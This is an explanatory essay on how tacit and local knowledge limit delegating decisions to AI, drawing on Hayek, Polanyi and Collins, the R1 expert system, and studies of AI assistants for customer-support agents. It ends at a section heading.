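# Tacit local knowledge as a limit on delegating decisions to AI systems

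## Tacit and local knowledge, and why they limit delegation

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Local knowledge is what people know about the particular circumstances of the time and place they are in. A shop manager who has heard that the street will close on Saturday has local knowledge, and can pass it on in a sentence. Codified knowledge is knowledge that somebody has recorded in a form that other people or machines can use without the holder's help.

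An AI system that makes or recommends decisions works from codified knowledge, such as sales figures, court files, patient charts, and source code. The practitioner, the person who does the work and is close to the case, often knows more. If a good decision depends on that extra knowledge, handing the decision to the system means deciding without it, and the loss can be hard to notice because the system's data look complete. Sometimes nothing is lost, because what practitioners believe they know turns out to be noise.

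Most discussion of the problem draws on two mid-twentieth-century arguments, Friedrich Hayek's about economic planning and Michael Polanyi's about skill and perception. Writers often treat them as the same, but they describe different kinds of knowledge and call for different remedies.

### Hayek and the person on the spot

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), argues against central planning. Economists had debated for twenty-five years whether a planning board could run an economy as well as markets do, and much of the debate concerned calculation. Hayek thought the planner's problem came before calculation, in getting the necessary information. If a planner had all the relevant information about resources, preferences and available means, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. But nobody ever has that information, because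 it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people.

Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But these experts lack knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. Other people know, for example, that a machine is standing idle, or that a warehouse has surplus stock to draw on while a supplier is out of action. Hayek's best-known example is the shipper who earns a living by filling the otherwise empty or half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, which are cargo ships without a fixed route. The shipper knows that a certain ship has room on a certain voyage, and Hayek considered this knowledge just as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique.

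Hayek gave two reasons why local knowledge can't simply be reported to a central board. The first is that statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. The second is delay. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change; if everything went as expected, the old plan would still work. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day using facts they didn't have the day before, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. A board that had to gather and integrate all this knowledge before issuing orders would act too late. Hayek therefore concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

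Hayek's conclusion is less sweeping than its reputation. He also held that the person on the spot cannot decide well from local facts alone and needs a little information about the rest of the economy, which prices supply. If a source of tin disappears, the users of tin do not need to learn which mine closed or why. They see that tin has become more expensive and use less of it. Hayek wrote that local knowledge comes into use only if the decisions are left to its holder "or are made with his active coöperation". A system that consults the shipper before it books the cargo would satisfy that condition.

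The argument about statistics carries over only partly from planning boards to AI, because it depends partly on the tools of 1945. A modern system can keep a separate record for every ship, port and hour instead of lumping them together, which is one reason some economists now expect AI to make local knowledge transferable to headquarters. The argument about timing is harder to dismiss, because somebody or something has to create the record before the ship sails, and in many workplaces nobody does.

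### Polanyi and the clues nobody can name

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, is remembered for the slogan "we can know more than we can tell". He meant it as a claim about how attention works, though it sounds like a more general observation about inarticulate experts.

When you move a hand back and forth in front of your eyes, its apparent size, shape and colour change constantly, yet you see one unchanging hand. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Michael Polanyi (1966) explained this by many clues, including things at the edge of the visual field, the contraction of the eye muscles and signals from the inner ear. You attend *from* these clues to the hand, without attending to the clues themselves. Polanyi called the clues the proximal term and the hand the distal term, and used "tacit knowing" for the act that joins them. A person learning to feel their way in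 the dark with a stick develops this kind of attention slowly enough to notice the change. At first they feel jerks against the palm. With practice they feel the tip of the stick touching a wall, although the jerks still carry all the information.

This structure is why people struggle to put tacit knowledge into words. Polanyi wrote in a 1962 article that we can name the things we attend to, but are uncertain or quite ignorant of the things we rely on while attending to something else. Shifting attention to those things helps little and can do harm. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to go on playing, because the movements lose their connection to the music. Trying to extract expertise by stopping experts mid-task and asking what they are looking at is therefore likely to produce some wrong answers and spoil some of the work.

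The bicycle example also suggests that stating the rule behind a skill does not teach the skill. To stay upright, a cyclist must steer towards the side on which they are falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of their speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it does not keep a beginner from falling off. Polanyi judged that such a rule does not help a rider who does not know it tacitly. Similarly, medical students struggle for weeks to see true shapes in a lung X-ray, and their teachers cannot explain how to do it. The teachers show them cases instead, and each student has to discover the pattern and ends up as unable to describe it as the teacher was.

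Polanyi was describing people, though, and a machine does not have to learn a rule through physical practice before using it; an engineer can program a formula for balance directly into a controller. Polanyi's own evidence included a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not say which syllables they were. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and accepted it in 1960.) The subjects' knowledge was fully tacit, yet anyone with the experiment's log could identify the syllables by checking which ones came before a shock. Data may still show clearly what a person cannot say. This is the basis for the claim that machine learning avoids the problem Polanyi described,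 because it works from examples instead of stated rules.

### Where the two arguments part

One sentence is enough to describe Hayek's half-empty ship, but that sentence is worthless once the ship has sailed. Polanyi's cyclist has a lasting skill that no sentence can convey. Polanyi called the relation between clues and meaning "durable" once a person has established it. A company that somehow captured the cyclist's skill could use it for years, but it would have to capture the shipper's knowledge again next week.

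Hayek and Polanyi knew of each other's work, which may be why later readers merged their ideas. In *Hayek on tacit knowledge*, Oguz (2010) traces Hayek's vocabulary from skills and techniques of thought in the 1930s to "tacit knowledge" in the 1960s, and finds that Hayek used Polanyi's concept in many writings but stopped short of approving its implications. Hayek's 1945 argument does not need the concept. Even if everything the shipper knows could be put into words, a central board would still not have that knowledge where and when it needed it.

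Hayek and Polanyi also disagreed more deeply, about what tacit knowledge is. Festré and Østbye (2024), in *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy*, describe Hayek's tacit knowledge as a matter of abstract rules by which the brain classifies what it meets. Polanyi saw it as an activity of a whole person in a social and historical setting, and wrote that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. That thesis is of little use for deciding what to delegate, because it applies to reading a spreadsheet as much as to reading an X-ray. The narrower sense of tacit knowledge, as knowledge that its holder cannot fully articulate, at least separates some decisions from others.

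In that narrower sense, tacit and local are separate properties, and knowledge can have either, both or neither. Festré and Østbye quote the economist Mario Rizzo to this effect. People may hold local knowledge explicitly and be able to state it, generally with some effort. If they hold it tacitly, it passes to others through personal relationships, if at all. A port agent's feel for which captains keep their promises is both local and tacit.

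### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

After decades of watching scientists learn from one another, the sociologist Harry Collins came to think that Polanyi had grouped together kinds of tacit knowledge that are worth separating. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins sorts them by the obstacle to making the knowledge explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or does not realize that you need to be told, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The standard example, which Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, comes from Collins's early study of scientists trying to build a new type of high-voltage pulsed laser, the TEA laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram would put the capacitor, which was heavy and about the size of a car battery, on the bench and run a lead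 from it to the top electrode. Their lasers failed. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short and its inductance low, so the laser might work even if its builders did not understand inductance. The role of inductance was written down only later.

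Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body. Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book on the subject gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that science can in principle make such knowledge explicit, even if the cyclist never does.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by living in the group. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the accepted design of their detectors. One remarked that its author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they recognised it as fringe work and did not pursue it. Their reasons included a journal and an author they had never heard of, something about the style, and an outdated hostility to relativity theory. Collins and Thorne concede that one could try to turn a reason such as excessive self-citation into an index,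 but it is hard to know where to set the cut-off. Physicists also don't reject everything unusual. They considered an extravagant claim by Joe Weber about the sensitivity of a rival type of detector, and they consider such ideas more readily when the author has earned respect. Collins holds that nobody can make such judgements explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some genius may prove this wrong tomorrow.

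The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to a newcomer, who learns all three by spending time with someone who knows. So when a new AI system keeps making a certain kind of mistake, an organisation can't tell from the mistake alone whether one added sentence would fix it or whether the system lacks years of shared practice.

Collins and Thorne apply the scheme to large language models. They argue that physicists form their sense of what deserves attention largely by talking in small groups that trust each other, while the models learn from what people write down. Their claim is about access, since they say models could potentially learn from speech. They imagine placing a model inside a community of physicists, though they suspect it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology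 of knowledge*, also grants that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than older AI programs, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Collins and Thorne also argue that language models improve because the written record improves, not because the models reason better. One can reject that argument and still accept the point about access, because even a system that reasons well can't draw on a conversation it wasn't part of unless someone recorded it.

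### Four reasons why the knowledge is missing

Together, these accounts give four reasons why a system may lack something a practitioner knows. They should be considered separately because a solution to one often doesn't help with another.

Sometimes knowledge is tacit simply because nobody recorded it. The position of the capacitor, for example, could have been added to the diagram at any time. In such cases, a new field on a form or one good question may be enough. The difficulty is what Collins calls mismatched saliences, where the person who knows a fact does not realise it is worth mentioning and the person who needs it does not know what to ask.

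Practitioners cannot put some of their knowledge into words, so having them fill in more forms will not capture it. A developer can instead show the system examples of what practitioners decided, as a teacher shows X-rays to students. This can work only if the system also receives the information the practitioners relied on. For example, a model may learn a pattern that a radiologist cannot describe if it receives the X-ray images, but it has much less to go on if it receives only the radiologist's notes, which leave that pattern out.

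Other knowledge goes out of date. A system can learn from last year's records that ships on a certain route often sail half empty, but not whether tonight's ship has room. For that, the organisation needs a new observation from a sensor or a person when it makes the decision, and the observation has to arrive before the situation changes.

People also sometimes withhold what they know. Hayek's arbitrageur profits from differences in local prices and so has good reason not to disclose them. An employee may suspect that a full account of the job will be used to abolish it, and a branch manager may distort a forecast to get an easier target. Better recording technology does little to overcome these motives and may make people more guarded. A remedy has to change what people stand to gain or lose by sharing their knowledge, and even then the system should allow for some false reports.

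A single fact can be missing for several of these reasons. The port agent's feel for captains is unrecorded, hard to put into words and commercially valuable, and it goes out of date whenever a captain retires.

### What a system can achieve with the data it has

A little notation makes the limit exact. Write X for the data that both the practitioner and the system can see. Write U for the practitioner's private information, meaning whatever the practitioner can observe in the case and the system cannot. Y is the outcome, for example tomorrow's demand. An action *a* earns a payoff r(a, Y) that depends on how things turn out. The best average result that anyone can achieve from X alone is

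V(X) = E[ maxₐ E[ r(a, Y) | X ] ]

The inner part takes a case with certain data X and works out the expected payoff of each possible action. The maximum picks the best action for that case, and the outer E averages over all the cases that come up. Someone who sees both X and U can achieve

V(X, U) = E[ maxₐ E[ r(a, Y) | X, U ] ]

V(X, U) is never smaller than V(X), since a person who has both X and U can ignore U. The value of U is V(X, U) − V(X).

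V(X) does not depend on how the system computes its answer. More training data and a larger model can bring a system closer to V(X), which may be a very large improvement in practice, but they cannot take it past V(X). If two cases look identical in X and differ only in U, the system has no basis for treating them differently. A more capable system can, however, change what counts as X. It may infer from a jump in parking payments that something is happening in the street, in which case the fact was never wholly private, or it may ask for information it lacks.

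Private information U has value only when it changes the best action, so its value can be zero even when it predicts the outcome well. Suppose a manager knows that demand tomorrow will be 5 percent higher than usual, but the supplier delivers only full crates. If the best order is one crate either way, the manager's knowledge has no value for that decision.

The definition also describes what someone could gain from U by using it perfectly. Practitioners use it imperfectly, and many of them read X less well than a statistical model does. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a system together decide better than either would alone. This requires that the practitioner has real private information and uses it with some skill, and that the combination keeps the system's better reading of X.

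If a system has data only on X and Y, it cannot tell whether variation in Y comes from U or from chance. A shop's records may show that demand jumps on one day in five with no pattern. They will look the same whether the jumps are random or the manager could have predicted each one the day before. To work out whether a practitioner has anything to add, the system also needs some record of what the practitioner said or did.

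### Broken legs and street fairs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the most famous example of private information while arguing, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), that simple statistical rules predict human behaviour at least as well as trained clinicians do. Evidence for Meehl's view has accumulated for about a century, counting from the 1920s studies of parole prediction, as Recht (2025) does in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Recht also stresses the conditions of Meehl's prediction problems, which have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data.

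A good formula might give a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, even though the professor broke a leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include a term for them, so anyone who has seen the cast should overrule the estimate.

Meehl did not intend this as a general licence to override formulas. People who are allowed to do so find too many exceptions. The broken-leg example persuades because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and because a broken leg is almost certain to change the evening's plans. A clinician's impression that a patient seems "brittle" has neither property, but it can feel just as compelling to the clinician. How many false exceptions it takes to cancel the benefit of the real ones depends on the stakes and on how common real exceptions are, as a small example with a shop shows.

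A street fair is held near the shop on 20 percent of days, and demand is high only on those days. Ordering extra stock earns 100 on a fair day and loses 50 on any other day. The stocking system has no data on fairs. If it ordered extra stock every day, it would make 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 a day on average, so its best policy is never to order extra, which earns 0. More computing power would not improve this result without data on fairs. A manager who always knows when there is a fair, and orders extra stock only on those days, makes 0.2 × 100 = 20 a day on average. In the notation above, V(X) is 0 and V(X, U) is 20, so the value of U is 20.

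Real managers miss some fairs and report others that don't happen. Suppose a manager reports 80 percent of the fairs and raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the ordinary days. Over 100 days, the manager catches 16 of the 20 fairs, for a gain of 1,600. The manager also raises 16 false alarms on the 80 ordinary days, which cost 800. The net gain is 800, or 8 a day. The table shows how the daily average changes as false alarms become more common.

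| Who decides on extra stock | Earned on fair days | Lost on ordinary days | Net per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| System without data on fairs (never orders) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager who always knows | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Manager: 80% of fairs, 20% false alarms | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manager: 80% of fairs, 40% false alarms | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Manager: 80% of fairs, 50% false alarms | 16 | 20 | −4 |

The manager with 40 percent false alarms does know something. Without a report, the shop puts the chance of a fair at 20 percent, and a warning from this manager raises it to 16 in 48, or one third. But at one third, ordering only breaks even, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 100 balances a two-in-three chance of losing 50. The warning is informative, but acting on it earns the shop nothing on average. At 50 percent false alarms, the shop does better to ignore the warnings, and it loses an average of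 4 a day if it lets the manager override the system's recommendation.

False alarms outweigh correct calls more easily when the event is rare. Suppose the better manager, who raises a false alarm on 20 percent of days without a fair, works where fairs fall on only 5 percent of days. In 100 days, this manager catches 4 fairs, which earns 400, and raises 19 false alarms, which cost 950. The manager's skill hasn't changed, but a gain of 8 a day has become a loss of 5.50 a day. Broken legs are also rare, which is much of the reason Meehl's warning matters.

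The shop would like to know how often the manager is right before it lets the system defer, that is, pass the question to the manager instead of deciding itself. In principle, it could log every warning in advance and compare the log with what customers then wanted. But the till records sales, not demand. If nobody orders extra stock for a fair day, the shelves are empty by noon, and unless someone counts the customers who leave with nothing, that day's data look much like any other day's.

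## Customer support AI that learns from skilled agents

One way to give a machine practitioners' knowledge is to question them and turn their answers into if-then rules, as developers of programs called expert systems did in the 1970s and 1980s. Oravec's *Canning Knowledge* describes one that Campbell Soup acquired in 1985 to gauge how long to cook its products. Aldo Cimino, one of the experts behind it, was retiring after forty-four years, and the company reportedly wanted to replace Cimino with the program so that it would not have to train apprentices.

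### Asking experts for rules

A better-documented case is R1, later called XCON, at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where the 90 or so parts went. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building R1 in December 1978 with two manuals and the help of a DEC engineer who had studied the task. By April 1979, it had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders.

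At that point McDermott guessed that R1 had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only about a third. He recounts in *The Formative Years* that he spent the next five months giving R1 harder orders and showing the results to DEC's experts. When an expert found a mistake, discussing it with McDermott usually brought up several other rules the expert had never mentioned. R1 grew to 750 rules, and the special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts swore they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the job, but they were wrong. He concluded that experts could apparently supply missing knowledge only when the program's mistakes showed them what was missing.

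The experts had little trouble stating a rule when shown a wrong configuration, so most of this knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. The obstacle was instead what Collins calls "mismatched saliences".

In late 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. After assembly plants began using it, their staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders between May and December 1980. Some reports came from confusion or bad input data, but many exposed wrong or missing rules, because R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

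About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and McDermott had built R1 to add the missing parts. A plant manager complained that this made the program less useful, because the plant assembled what it could and contacted the customer about the rest instead of adding parts itself. This shocked McDermott, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for building R1. The experts had explained how the parts fitted together, but nobody had mentioned what a plant did when parts were missing. Once the manager had spoken up, the repair took less than a month's work.

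In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's own staff needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a similar system at AT&T, cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 percent of R1's product knowledge changed every year. It also reports that R1 may have reached 6,000 rules. If the rules changed at the same rate as the product knowledge, DEC's staff had to revise about ten of them every working day.

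Developers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An expert system can use only what somebody has drawn out of an expert and written down. That work is slow, and it has to continue as long as the products keep changing.

### Polanyi's paradox

Even unlimited time for interviews would not have captured some knowledge. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named this problem "Polanyi's paradox", after Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. The paradox helps economists explain which jobs computers take over. Programmers can automate bookkeeping because people can state its rules, but they cannot write a program for a task whose rules nobody can state.

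Autor also described how computer scientists were trying to get around this problem by building machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules that people apply without understanding them. This promised to help with both difficulties in getting knowledge out of people, who may be unable to explain a rule or may not think to mention it. A system can learn from an engineer's past orders and finished configurations without an explanation. It helps less with keeping the knowledge up to date, because examples from last year only cover the parts in use then.

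### A chat assistant for 5,000 agents

Customer support was one of the first ordinary workplaces where economists could study AI that learns from skilled workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; journal version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners in the United States by text chat. A session took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution. They also had skills that are hard to put in a manual, such as calming an angry customer or knowing when to ask for clarification.

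The company that supplied the assistant started with OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, and trained it further on past support conversations, each labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it had taken. The developers gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. They didn't have to ask those agents what they were doing, because a model with enough labelled conversations can learn which replies tend to come before a quick solution. A further round of training favoured empathetic replies and relevant technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language.

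During a chat, the assistant suggested replies for the agent to send and provided links to the company's internal documentation. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them. If the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

The software company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget capped the number of users, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in an agent's work after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. In simplified form, their equation is

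output(i, t) = δ(t) + α(i) + β · AI(i, t) + γ · tenure(i, t) + error

Here *i* is an agent, *t* is a month, and AI(i, t) is 1 if the agent had the assistant that month and 0 otherwise. The term δ(t) accounts for whatever affected everyone in a given month, such as tax season, α(i) for lasting differences between agents, and the tenure term for improvement with experience. The coefficient β is the average change in output associated with having the assistant, after accounting for these factors.

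The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by an estimated 0.30, or about 15 percent of the 1.97 they had solved before. Raw averages make the gain look much bigger. The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace* (2023), an opinion piece, compared 1.7 problems an hour for agents who never had the assistant with 2.5 for agents who did, a gap of almost half. But the agents who got the assistant were already solving 2.0 an hour beforehand. Managers chose who got it first, so even the adjusted estimate is somewhat uncertain. An earlier pilot gave about 25 randomly chosen agents access and produced similar results, but the economists had no data on its control group, so they compared those agents with all the agents who still lacked the assistant.

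Most of the gain came from speed, as chats became 8.5 percent shorter and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The effect varied widely with agents' skill. Those in the bottom fifth for skill solved 36 percent more problems an hour with the assistant. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The top fifth for skill showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. These results are consistent with the assistant passing the habits of skilled agents on to novices, since the skilled agents already had those habits.

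Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in what the agents wrote. They converted messages into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The similarity between low-skill and high-skill agents' messages was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, mostly because the low-skill agents' writing changed. That increase is sizeable, since a skilled agent's own messages from before and after the assistant's introduction score only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because customers may also have started asking about different things. The similarity could also have risen because agents pasted in suggestions from the same program, which would make their messages more alike whether or not they had learned anything.

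Software outages made it possible to test whether agents had learned from the assistant or only pasted its suggestions. When it went down, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for only one month were not much faster. During outages, the gain appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy. The data for individual chats also record how long each chat lasted but not whether the agent solved the problem, so agents may have kept their speed but lost some accuracy.

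The 15 percent gain also includes effects other than tacit skill passing from one agent to another. The assistant gave agents faster access to codified knowledge in documents the company had already written. It also made their English more fluent, especially in the Philippines. The time saved per chat was about 10 percent on the most routine topics, 14 percent on moderately rare ones and 11 percent on the rarest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that links to documentation may have been especially useful when agents would otherwise have had to search for the answer. A good search tool might have provided part of that benefit.

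### Why support chats suited the method

Support agents who work by text learn almost everything about a case from the chat, since they cannot see or hear the customer, and they reply there too. In the notation of the previous section, X was nearly complete and U was small. The training data contained both the clues that skilled agents relied on and what they did in response.

Agents knew things that were not in old chats. In weekly meetings, their managers might tell them how to fix a new software bug or explain a change in tax law. The assistant could learn this only after agents had used it in enough chats and the developers had retrained the model. Until then, customers depended on agents who had been at the meeting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the company's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable, and that in a faster-changing business an assistant might promote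 outdated practices. DEC's staff had the same trouble with R1, though they updated it by rewriting rules, while the assistant needs new examples from people who already know the answer.

A stronger model would ease some of these difficulties. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-3, need fewer examples, and can ask customers better questions. A company could also give such a model any notes taken at the weekly meetings.

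The outcome labels also mattered, because a model that only imitates agents will copy their bad habits along with their good ones. This company knew which chats had ended with a solved problem, so its supplier could train the model to prefer what had worked. Many organisations have years of records of their staff's decisions but hardly any records of the results.

Finally, a person sent every reply, and agents passed over more than 60 percent of the suggestions. The 15 percent gain therefore came from the assistant and the agent together, and it does not show what would have happened if the model had answered customers directly. Agents may have caught many bad suggestions or thrown away good ones.

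That check may weaken with time. Agents of all skill levels followed more suggestions as the months went by. The increase was as fast among the most skilled agents as among everyone else, although following suggestions seems to have made their work slightly worse. Their chats are also used to train later versions of the assistant, so if these agents increasingly send text that the assistant wrote, developers will have fewer new solutions to train on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the assistant during their study, but they suggest that companies may need to pay people for what they contribute to training. Without such pay, a skilled agent may have good reason to keep a useful trick private.

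### A randomised experiment at Alibaba

Newer evidence comes from an experiment at Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, which Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Generative AI in Action*. The experiment included 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The work was simpler than at the software company. Chats averaged under eight minutes and covered matters such as refunds and late deliveries, and agents usually handled more than one at a time.

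Alibaba's customers already started with a chatbot that looked up their orders and offered solutions from a fixed list, and they could go on to a person if it failed to help. The experiment tested the assistant only on cases that reached a person, so, like the American study, it doesn't show how well a model would do alone.

Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and the length of chats by 1.1 percent. It raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of using the assistant by, in effect, dividing the effect of access by the amount of use that access produced. By that estimate, agents who used it in every chat would identify problems 27.6 percent faster and get ratings 0.184 points higher.

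However, the assistant made no detectable difference to how often customers came back with the same problem. About 38 percent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days. This is probably because the solution often lay outside the conversation. Agents sometimes had to contact the seller or get approval through another system, and writing a better message to the customer would not change the seller's answer.

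Customers rated only 15 percent of chats, and their ratings rose while the rate of repeat contacts, a sign of unsolved problems, stayed the same. A developer who used ratings to measure success would train the model to copy the agents customers liked, who may not be the agents who solved the most problems.

The best agents again did worse with the assistant. Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. The evidence on this point is firmer than in the American study because the control group included equally high scorers. High scorers tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and those in the control group would have done so too.

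Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted the way top agents worked. When these agents used it, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, replied more slowly, and had more customers contact support again within ten minutes. If so, the problem was timing and attention, and better suggestions alone would not fix it. The finding is limited because these were the best of a group of newcomers, most of them only four or five months into the job, and Taobao's matching system may have sent them different kinds of chats than it sent weaker agents.

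### From this skill to other skills

The Bulwark's piece concluded from the American study that AI chat tools may resolve Polanyi's paradox for "soft" skills in general, including drive and perseverance. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* takes almost the opposite view, that AI can use tacit knowledge only after somebody has put it into words.

The support agents are a counterexample to the Brookings view. They never described their skill to anyone, but they exercised it in writing, and a model was able to learn something from what they wrote. Brookings' evidence comes from 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work. Recorded features, such as a programme's length and the state of the local economy, explained only about 30 percent of the variation in the results of vocational training. The commentary attributes much of the rest to the experience of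 the people who ran the programmes. That may be right, but measurement error and unrecorded features would also produce unexplained variation, as the commentary acknowledges.

The Bulwark makes the opposite mistake. An assistant can give an agent the text of a calm reply to a shouting customer, even if the agent would not have thought of it, but it can't supply perseverance this way because perseverance isn't text. More generally, the fact that a model learned this tacit skill doesn't show that models can learn tacit skills in general. This one was learnable because the chats recorded what the agents saw and did, the company measured the results, and the same problems came up repeatedly before the answers changed. Those conditions are separate from the question of how much judgment resists description.

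R1 is a useful test case for this because its builders wrote down what went wrong. Suppose DEC had trained a modern model on thousands of past orders and the configurations its experts had approved. The model would probably have learned many of the special cases that took McDermott months of conversation to find, including some the experts were sure they had already covered. It would have made the same mistake with incomplete orders, unless DEC had also given it records of what the plants built and what they asked customers. Because nearly half of the product knowledge changed each year, the model would always have had too few examples for the newest parts, and somebody would still have had to ask an engineer about them.

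## How much of expert judgment can be put into words

The support assistant learned from skilled agents who had never described their skill. That doesn't show how much of the skill somebody could have written down if the company had tried. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* for people who judge texts, such as editors, peer reviewers and the maintainers who decide which changes enter a software project. They compared how well a computer predicts these people's choices from written criteria with how well it does after training on past choices.

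### Judgments that people had already made

The dataset holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, divided into 42 prediction tasks from seven domains: software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Some tasks involve predicting a gatekeeper's decision, such as whether a maintainer merges a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) or a conference accepts a paper. Others involve the choices of editors or juries, such as best-paper awards. The rest involve the combined reactions of a crowd, such as upvotes on a story or citations of a paper.

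Spangher and colleagues used "found" judgments, which people had made for purposes other than the study, because newcomers learn a field's standards from similar evidence, by noticing what gets accepted and rewarded. People who know that a researcher is watching also tend to fall back on reasons they can state, which would hide what the study was looking for. But found judgments are noisy. A maintainer may turn down good code because the project has other priorities, and citations measure attention as well as quality.

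Only 28 of the tasks ended up with the models needed to measure how much of expert judgment cannot be put into words. The researchers withdrew the patent task after discovering that they had given their models a document only for applications with one of the two outcomes, which revealed the outcome.

### Three ways to predict a judgment

The *verifiable model* relies on programs that check a text. For a pull request, a program can run the project's tests and count how many previously failing tests now pass.

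The *articulated model* keeps those programs and adds rubrics, criteria written in words. One criterion for a mathematical answer is that every inference is justified and no steps are skipped. A language model reads the text and marks each criterion as met, half met, not met or not applicable. In both the verifiable and the articulated model, another model learns from past judgments how much weight to give each score.

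The *full model* reads the texts themselves. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on texts paired with people's judgments of them. One version also received the criterion scores, and they used whichever version did better.

To compare the models, take one text that people chose and one that they passed over, both at random. A model's AUC is the probability that it scores the chosen text higher. Guessing gives 0.5, so whatever a model has learned appears as the amount above 0.5. The two gaps are differences between AUCs:

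verifiability gap = AUC(articulated) − AUC(verifiable)

articulability gap = AUC(full) − AUC(articulated)

Tasks differ in how predictable they are, so Spangher and colleagues also divide by what the full model achieves above chance:

articulated share = (AUC(articulated) − 0.5) / (AUC(full) − 0.5)

On r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt, the full model predicts upvotes with an AUC of 0.792 and the articulated model with an AUC of 0.665. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the articulated share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 percent, and the articulability gap is the other 43 percent. The table gives one task from each domain.

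| Judgment | Verifiable | Articulated | Full | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article's place on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| US agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
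| Citations of a research paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvotes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

### Looking for the missing criteria

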